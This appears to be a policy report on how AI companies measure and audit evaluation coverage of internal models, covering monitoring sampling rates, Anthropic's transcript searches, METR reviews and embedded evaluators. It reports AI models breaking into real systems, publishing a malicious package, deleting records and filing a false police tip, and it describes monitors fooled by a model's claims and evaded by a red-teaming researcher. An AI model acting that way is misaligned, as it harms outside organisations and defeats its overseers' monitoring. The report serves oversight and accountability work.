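| What the company counts | Coverage | Question the figure answers |
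|---|---|---|
| Models | 90% | How far have the evaluators got through their list? |
| All internal output | 70% | How much of the models' work comes from a model that somebody has evaluated? |
| Output of agents that can change real systems | 45% | How much of the work that could do direct damage comes from an evaluated model? |

All three figures are correct. A manager deciding whether to hire more evaluators needs the first figure, and a director deciding whether to give agents more permissions needs the last. If the company publishes only "90% of internal models evaluated", most readers will take it as an answer to the director's question and think coverage is twice as high as it is.

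The output figures are also better for deciding what to test next. Suppose one of the five models accounts for 40 of the 55 percentage points. Evaluating it would raise the share of models covered only from 90% to 92%, but coverage of agents from 45% to 85%.

CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports a real ratio of this kind, though for monitoring rather than evaluation. METR estimated that OpenAI's monitoring system was set up to cover between 75% and 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models.

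The answer grader barely affects any of the three measures, even the 45% figure, although its scores shape the company's next model. The company could separately track the share of its training data and scores that comes from evaluated models.

Coverage also has to be measured separately for each risk. If 45 of 50 models have a current biology test but only 30 have been tested for sabotage, coverage is 90% for biology and 60% for sabotage. Both figures depend on the list of models being complete. If a comparison of records revealed ten more models that nobody had evaluated, coverage for biology would fall to 75% (45 of 60).

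### What a clean sample can rule out

If the company evaluates the remaining models and claims that every call now goes to an evaluated one, someone could test the claim by choosing 3,000 calls at random from the inference logs. They would trace each call to the exact weights that produced the response, then to the evaluation of those weights. A sample is practical when the logs hold only model names, because people have to do the tracing. If the logs hold reliable fingerprints of the weights, software can check every call instead.

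Suppose all 3,000 sampled calls went to evaluated models. If the true share of calls to unevaluated models is *p*, the chance of a sample with no such calls is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. If the true share were higher, the sample would have had more than a 95% chance of including at least one such call. For any sample with no such calls, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of calls checked.

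If the company makes 100 million calls a day, a limit of 0.1% still allows 100,000 calls a day to models that nobody has evaluated, enough for 1,000 agents making 100 calls each. To bring the limit down to 1,000 calls a day, someone would have to trace 300,000 calls without finding a problem.

Sampling the riskiest calls separately is more efficient. If agents that can change real systems make 2 million of the 100 million daily calls, finding no unevaluated calls in a sample of 3,000 from that group would put the upper limit for the group at about 2,000 a day. The sample also has to be properly random, because one taken on a weekday afternoon could miss a training pipeline that runs only at night.

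Low sampling rates make rare uses hard to find. A commentary by ai.rud.is (2026) lists the rates at which Anthropic's internal monitoring checks different kinds of traffic for bad behaviour. One monitor checks all the reasoning from common agent set-ups, and another checks 25% of impactful actions by common coding agents. The rate falls to 0.2% for other traffic that involves tools and to 0.02%, applied inconsistently, for everything else. Putting most of the effort into agents is sensible, but a program that made 1,000 calls in the last group would have only about an 18% chance of having even one checked, assuming the monitor picked calls independently at the stated rate. At 0.2%, the chance would be about 86%.

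The statistical limit also doesn't cover calls that the company never logged. Suppose Heron's company makes 110 million calls a day and logs 100 million. The other 10 million could all go to unevaluated models, and the sample would look the same. Anthropic's contractor platforms had this kind of gap. The Next Web reported that the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging. A company can look for unlogged calls by comparing its logs with the computing it used. If the chips that run its models did 10% more work than the logged calls can explain, someone should find out what the extra work was.

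### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for break-ins looked thorough but missed something important because staff left some records out. A search for unregistered models could miss things for the same reason.

Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July they had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

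On 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that these were the only incidents. They were not. A week later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth, which had happened in January. In order of the models' age, the four were:

- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.
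- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, downloading user data and deleting records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

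All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and each time the instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. One of the four models was an early checkpoint and another was an internal research model, so a search limited to the final versions of public models would have missed half the incidents.

Anthropic found the January case late because its July search started from an incomplete set of transcripts. To get through the transcripts quickly, it had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI system looks for the relevant material. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling transcripts for a different purpose, to share with METR. A company can look for such gaps deliberately by comparing its register with other records.

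Better records might have exposed the January incident much sooner. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. A network log records a connection to the outside world regardless of what anyone believes about the test environment or what the model writes about it. In his letter, Casar asked whether anyone had collected such logs for these evaluations and who was responsible for reading them.

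After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and logs from agents that other agents had started. The search had two stages:

1. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
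2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much stronger evidence than the July search, mainly because Anthropic searched so widely. The search isn't quite complete, since it covered "many" evaluations rather than all of them, and Anthropic's description doesn't specifically mention ordinary work by staff.

Finding all four known incidents again is a weak test of the method. A search that catches 80% of such cases would still have about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of catching all four. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

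Using Claude as the reviewer adds some doubt. In a separate test, Anthropic ran part of its regular offline monitoring on the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. A company searching old transcripts could run the review with and without the model's reasoning and compare the results.

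### Less serious cases that came later

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases that the company considered significantly less severe. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

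In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip from a supposed witness. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police system marked the tip as spam. The department said that the model submitted the tip on 18 July and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. It called the delay "unacceptable".

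These cases don't contradict the September result, which ruled out only incidents of similar or worse severity. But a search designed to find break-ins could easily miss a false tip, because filling in a form is normal for a web agent. Anthropic has since cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is a much more reliable way to prevent such cases than searching for them afterwards.

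Because these searches are expensive, companies also have an incentive not to run them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A company that never looks may therefore never have anything to report. Anthropic started its search because of another company's bad news. If companies ran such searches on a fixed schedule, they would not need news like that to prompt them.

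### Internal audit

Whoever runs these checks should not also be responsible for the register, the models or the launch date. Many large organisations give this work to an internal audit function, a team that tests whether the company's controls work and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work at an AI company. The head of audit would propose a plan based on the company's main risks, and the board would approve it.

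The reporting line matters most. If the head of audit reported to the head of research, a finding that the company's best model had no current evaluation would go first to the person it embarrassed. A board can ask for an explanation and insist on a deadline for fixing the problem. Internal auditors are also supposed to have unrestricted access to the company's information, so they can check more deeply and more often than most outsiders.

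Gomez and colleagues describe audits at three levels:

- **Models:** whether evaluations reflect what a model can really do. This gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but it needs scarce specialists and quickly goes out of date.
- **Systems:** whether access controls, logs and monitoring work in practice. Ordinary security auditors already have most of the skills.
- **Governance:** who can approve, escalate or overrule a decision. These arrangements change slowly and are relatively cheap to check.

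Systems are the best place to start an audit of evaluation coverage. An auditor at Heron's company could compare the records, choose the 3,000 calls, and try to start a harmless, unregistered test model on every cluster to see whether the gate blocks it. The auditor could then read the list of exceptions to see who approved them. None of this would catch weak elicitation, so the company would still need an occasional audit by someone who knows how to test models.

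Internal audit has worked in other industries for decades, but it would be harder at AI companies because new models appear so often. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an auditor who visited once a year would find about three new releases and an unknown number of new internal models. More frequent audits would take more of the developers' time. The company could instead automate the comparison of records and run it every day, and the auditor could check a few times a year that the automation still works.

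Making the auditors independent is harder. Staff auditors can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, but they depend on the company for their jobs. An outside firm is more independent, but the company may hesitate to give it access to logs and code. Gomez and colleagues prefer an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. They also relay a concern that real independence may be difficult in fast-moving companies still led by their founders. A board that rarely challenges the founder is unlikely to act on an unwelcome audit report.

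The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The companies can decide how to do this. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking AI companies' overall controls or their compliance with their own safety policies.

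Auditors also need a record to audit. If an engineer copies a small model onto a spare machine that is not connected to the company's systems, a colleague nearby may be the only person who could report it. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded the channels for staff to report breaches of its safety policy and added an informal way to ask whether something might be a breach. The informal route may well be more useful for finding missed models, because most are probably oversights and asking a question is much easier than accusing a colleague.

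## Review by people outside the company

Auditors and staff inside a company can find a model that was never evaluated because they can check which models are in use. Outsiders usually have only what the company publishes. A published evaluation covers only the model tested, so readers can't tell which other models staff were using at the time.

Missing safety documents are much easier to notice with public models. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. Anyone could see that the documents were missing at release, but outsiders don't know to look for them when a model is internal. The public apparently first heard of Anthropic's Model 3 and Model 4 on 5 November 2026, when METR mentioned them in a report. Anthropic had finished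 training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so both came too late for its August risk report.

### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer would need the company's model register, along with the usage figures, logs and computing records that can show what the register leaves out. Talking to staff would also help, because they know which models they use and may mention a machine that sends no logs. The reviewer would need to run the most capable internal model too, because the company's own tests may have understated what it can do.

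Codenames can make outside review harder. METR noted that Anthropic had given it codenames, such as "Model 3", that differed from those used inside the company. There may be good security reasons for this, but a reviewer who knows only the external codename can't search the logs for the model. If the company also shared a fingerprint of the model's weights, the reviewer could match records to the model without learning its internal name.

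### METR's pilot at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the results of a pilot review of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and worked like this:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.
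2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote one public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

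METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

The pilot assessed companies rather than individual model releases, and METR designed it so it could be repeated periodically. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) calls this approach much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model when it goes public. That seems right for internal models, because a periodic review covers whatever models the company is using at the time.

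METR studied misalignment using each company's best models and did not audit evaluation coverage. A company could have taken part in good faith while another of its teams was running an untested, specialised biology model.

### Silent withdrawal and redactions

METR says it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability". A company could leave at any point before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not disclose that it had left. Readers therefore can't tell whether four companies started or five. If a company with an embarrassing result had dropped out, the industry would have looked safer than it was.

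Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits this was a subjective judgement. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk.

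METR says it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design and its later decisions. One reader commented under the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing it has described gives a strong reason to doubt them. But unflattering details that seem irrelevant may be useful for assessing coverage. If a company could not say how many models it was running, that might not change an estimate of rogue deployment risk, but a reader interested in coverage would especially want to know it.

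### Was it really the most capable model?

METR doesn't explain in its executive summary how it checked that each company had provided its most capable model. A company could provide the wrong one by mistake. Which model is most capable depends on the test, as Model 2's uneven lead over Mythos 5 later showed, and it can change during a review. Anthropic gave its staff the first version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, eight days after the pilot's window opened, so a reviewer given the company's best model on the first day would soon have needed the newer one.

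A reviewer could check in several ways:

- List the largest recent training runs from the computing records and ask what became of each.
- Ask engineers, in private, which model they choose for their hardest work.
- Look up which weights the research teams' requests went to, and compare their fingerprints with those of the model supplied.
- Have a named executive sign a statement that no stronger model was in use at any time during the review.

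The signed statement is the weakest evidence, but it takes little effort and makes it harder for the company to dismiss a later discovery as a misunderstanding. These checks would catch most mistakes and make a deliberate substitution much riskier, but none of them would catch a small team that was hiding a model on its own machines.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. By the end of November it had apparently not published one, though it had published work on individual companies. By then the pilot's evidence was more than eight months old, and METR had expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

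### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will "work toward" outside review of its risk reports. It must arrange a review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the report is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the research threshold, but this didn't clearly trigger the requirement, which depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold.

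When the rule applies, the reviewer gets a nearly unredacted report and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic asks the reviewer whether the information is adequate, whether the reasoning is sound, where the reviewer disagrees, how to reduce the risks, and whether the redactions are reasonable. It doesn't ask whether the report left out a model, so a reviewer could answer all of these questions well without learning that another model existed. Anthropic's yearly outside check of its procedures is a better place to ask about omitted models, because the policy's scope rules are procedures too.

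METR has reviewed several of these documents. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, which included five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

The next review covered the February risk report's section on automated research, which relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff. Anthropic had written that none of them believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Five people had at first given answers that didn't rule the threshold out, and when Anthropic followed up, one of them never directly answered the question. The most sceptical answer available was also only "<50% chance", so even 16 such answers would have been consistent with a risk anywhere from zero to nearly half.

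The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found the evidence inadequate. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion anyway, because its own tests supported it and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A reviewer of an unreleased model has no such record of public use, so if the company's evidence is weak, the reviewer has to ask for more or decline to agree.

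The review was also slow. METR began on 6 March and published on 8 May. Anthropic's staff got the stronger Mythos Preview ten days before the review began, so METR was reviewing an account of a model that was no longer Anthropic's best.

The August report shows how much a public version can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. Both versions can be accurate, but a reader of the public one would probably have thought the company was surer than it was.

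### Evaluators who work inside the company

Outside reviewers can learn things by working inside a company that they can't learn from reading its reports, even unredacted ones. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model would, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Nobody could have learned this from a system card. The monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes.

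Amodei proposed in September that AI companies should have outside evaluators working inside them permanently. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report. The first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

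Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for independence, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. One condition was that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the AI companies. Accenture seems to fail this condition because it and Anthropic have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

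This matters less for some parts of a coverage check than for others. If the logs contain a fingerprint that isn't on the register, a friendly auditor and a hostile one will find the same mismatch. But someone has to decide which logs to ask for and whether to accept a company's claim that a cluster is too sensitive, and a firm with other business to protect may accept it too easily. However, ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Anthropic will also work with evaluators other than Accenture.

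METR joined in October. Six of its employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Someone reviewing evaluation coverage can do without the architecture, but the ban on customer data could be a problem if the same servers and logs handle both customers' requests and the company's own.

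Critics have also questioned METR's independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, cited its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although companies have given it free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research* page. Of the two, METR has a much stronger claim to independence, but it still depends on the companies for access.

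Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest. It is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio's low tier is unfortunate because Anthropic's rule for including internal models in its risk reports has no trigger for biology, and a reviewer with a narrow assignment is unlikely to discover a model that the rule missed.

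The number of reviewers is another problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the resident examiners regulators place in large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams of them. He is probably right about a full audit, but six people could still check the list of models if software did the matching and they investigated the exceptions.

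OpenAI tried a smaller version from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

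The terms METR accepted in 2026 varied a good deal:

| Review | What the company could hold back | Could METR tell readers about redactions? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February–March | Any non-public information about itself, or everything if it withdrew | Yes, but it mentioned only those it judged highly relevant |
| Anthropic's February risk report, March–May | The whole review, by veto | Yes, but there were none |
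| OpenAI's monitoring, July–August | Sensitive information, and all but a broad summary | No |
| Speed of Anthropic's research, August–October | Any non-public information | Yes, and whether its findings depended on them |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Narrowly defined categories | Yes, and it can dispute them |

The last arrangement is the best for readers. It is also the newest, and nobody knows how Anthropic will respond the first time METR wants to publish something seriously damaging.

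### The auditors promised at the White House

In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House that commits their companies to independent external auditors. This could bring outsiders into xAI, which is not in METR's four-company pilot. But the accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide notes that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what they can publish. An auditor who may examine only the models on a list the company supplies can't tell whether the list is complete. Illinois will require audits of large developers by law from 2028.

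### Staff who report concerns

Employees are the only people certain to have seen the models used inside a company. Anthropic promises to share each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Employees who have used a model every day for a month would have good reason to ask why a report omits it.

Anthropic staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or by name, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't answer to that officer. The company promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

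However, the reporting channel covers breaches of the policy, and leaving a model out may not be a breach. If Anthropic never decided that a model's risks were significantly greater, the policy allowed the omission, and a report about it could lead to no action. Even if a report is substantiated, the public may not hear about it, because Anthropic says only that it "may" give public notice.

Employees can talk to a reviewer more easily than they can file a complaint. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR has asked AI developers to allow private interviews. This is sensible because an engineer may not mention an unregistered model in front of the manager who was responsible for registering it.

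### What an internal-use report should contain

In 2026, Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a single standard for the internal-use reports that California, New York and the EU expect from companies. They combine three risk factors with two threat vectors, one of which is the insider threat, and suggest key indicators for each of the six combinations. They say the report should also describe the safeguards and the risk that remains.

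They think a company can generally limit the report to its most capable or highest-risk internal model. This keeps the work manageable and suits a report about risk, but it is a poor rule for coverage because the company must already have compared all its models to know which one to report on. Adding a one-page list of the other models, with dates of first use and last evaluation, would fix this with little extra work.

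Charnock and colleagues, in their paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, sort the information into four categories. Charnock and colleagues cover capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weigh the benefits and risks of disclosure in each. They intend the framework both for public documents and for private reports to regulators. For the research agent at Heron's fictional company, an entry at the end of April might look like this:

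| Category | Entry | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Checkpoint 7 not evaluated; final version tested on 1 April, without tools | Everyone |
| Usage | In use since 9 March; can launch training runs without approval | Everyone, with job counts for the regulator |
| Safety mitigations | Logging only | Regulator and outside reviewer |
| Governance | The researcher who runs the agent is its only owner | Everyone |

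A table like this would embarrass the company but reveal very little to a competitor. The row on mitigations is more sensitive, because a thief or a malicious employee would benefit from knowing that nothing is being blocked. Maheshwari and colleagues make a similar distinction and would share the indicators on insider threats mainly with regulators, in confidence.

### Questions for a reviewer to ask

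A reviewer with limited time could learn most of what matters about coverage from eight questions:

1. Which models did anyone use for real work during the period, and which records besides the register support that list?
2. Which was the most capable in each risk area, and did the reviewer get to run it?
3. How much of the internal work did each model do, and how much computing can nobody account for?
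4. When did staff first use each model, and when did evaluators last test that exact version with those tools?
5. Which risks has nobody tested it for?
6. Which safeguards were off, for whom, and until when?
7. Which models did the company leave out of its last report, who decided, and on what date?
8. What did the company refuse to show, and which employees could the reviewer not speak to alone?

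A company that answers the first question with only its register has not really answered it. The last question is easy to skip out of politeness. In its October proposals to developers, METR asked for transparency about both redactions and limits on access. A report that includes both lets readers see how far its conclusions extend.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies have real reasons to keep some information from outsiders. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what was speeding up Anthropic's AI development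 could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

It is a fair argument about training methods, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. A government could reduce that reliance without publishing anything. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report.

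The argument for secrecy is much weaker for evaluation coverage. A reviewer can report that a company used 50 models in a quarter and had current evaluations for 45 without revealing how the models were trained. Even a bare list of the models has some commercial value, since a rival might guess from it how often the company finishes a new one, but the company could publish the count and give the list only to a regulator.

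Security is a better reason for caution, because each additional reviewer could leak information or lose a laptop. OpenAI addressed this by escorting the two researchers and keeping their devices on its premises. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR. These measures are tedious but workable, and someone reviewing evaluation coverage rarely needs a copy of the model's weights.

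The time a review takes is harder to reduce. METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and included about 15 interviews, as well as frequent meetings with two of the company's most knowledgeable researchers on the subject. Anthropic finished training two new models at around the same time. A reviewer who checks coverage by hand will therefore be working from an outdated list of models. If the company also sent the reviewer the results of an automatic daily comparison of its records, a new model could reach the reviewer's list within a day of its first use, and the interviews could concentrate on why nobody had registered it.
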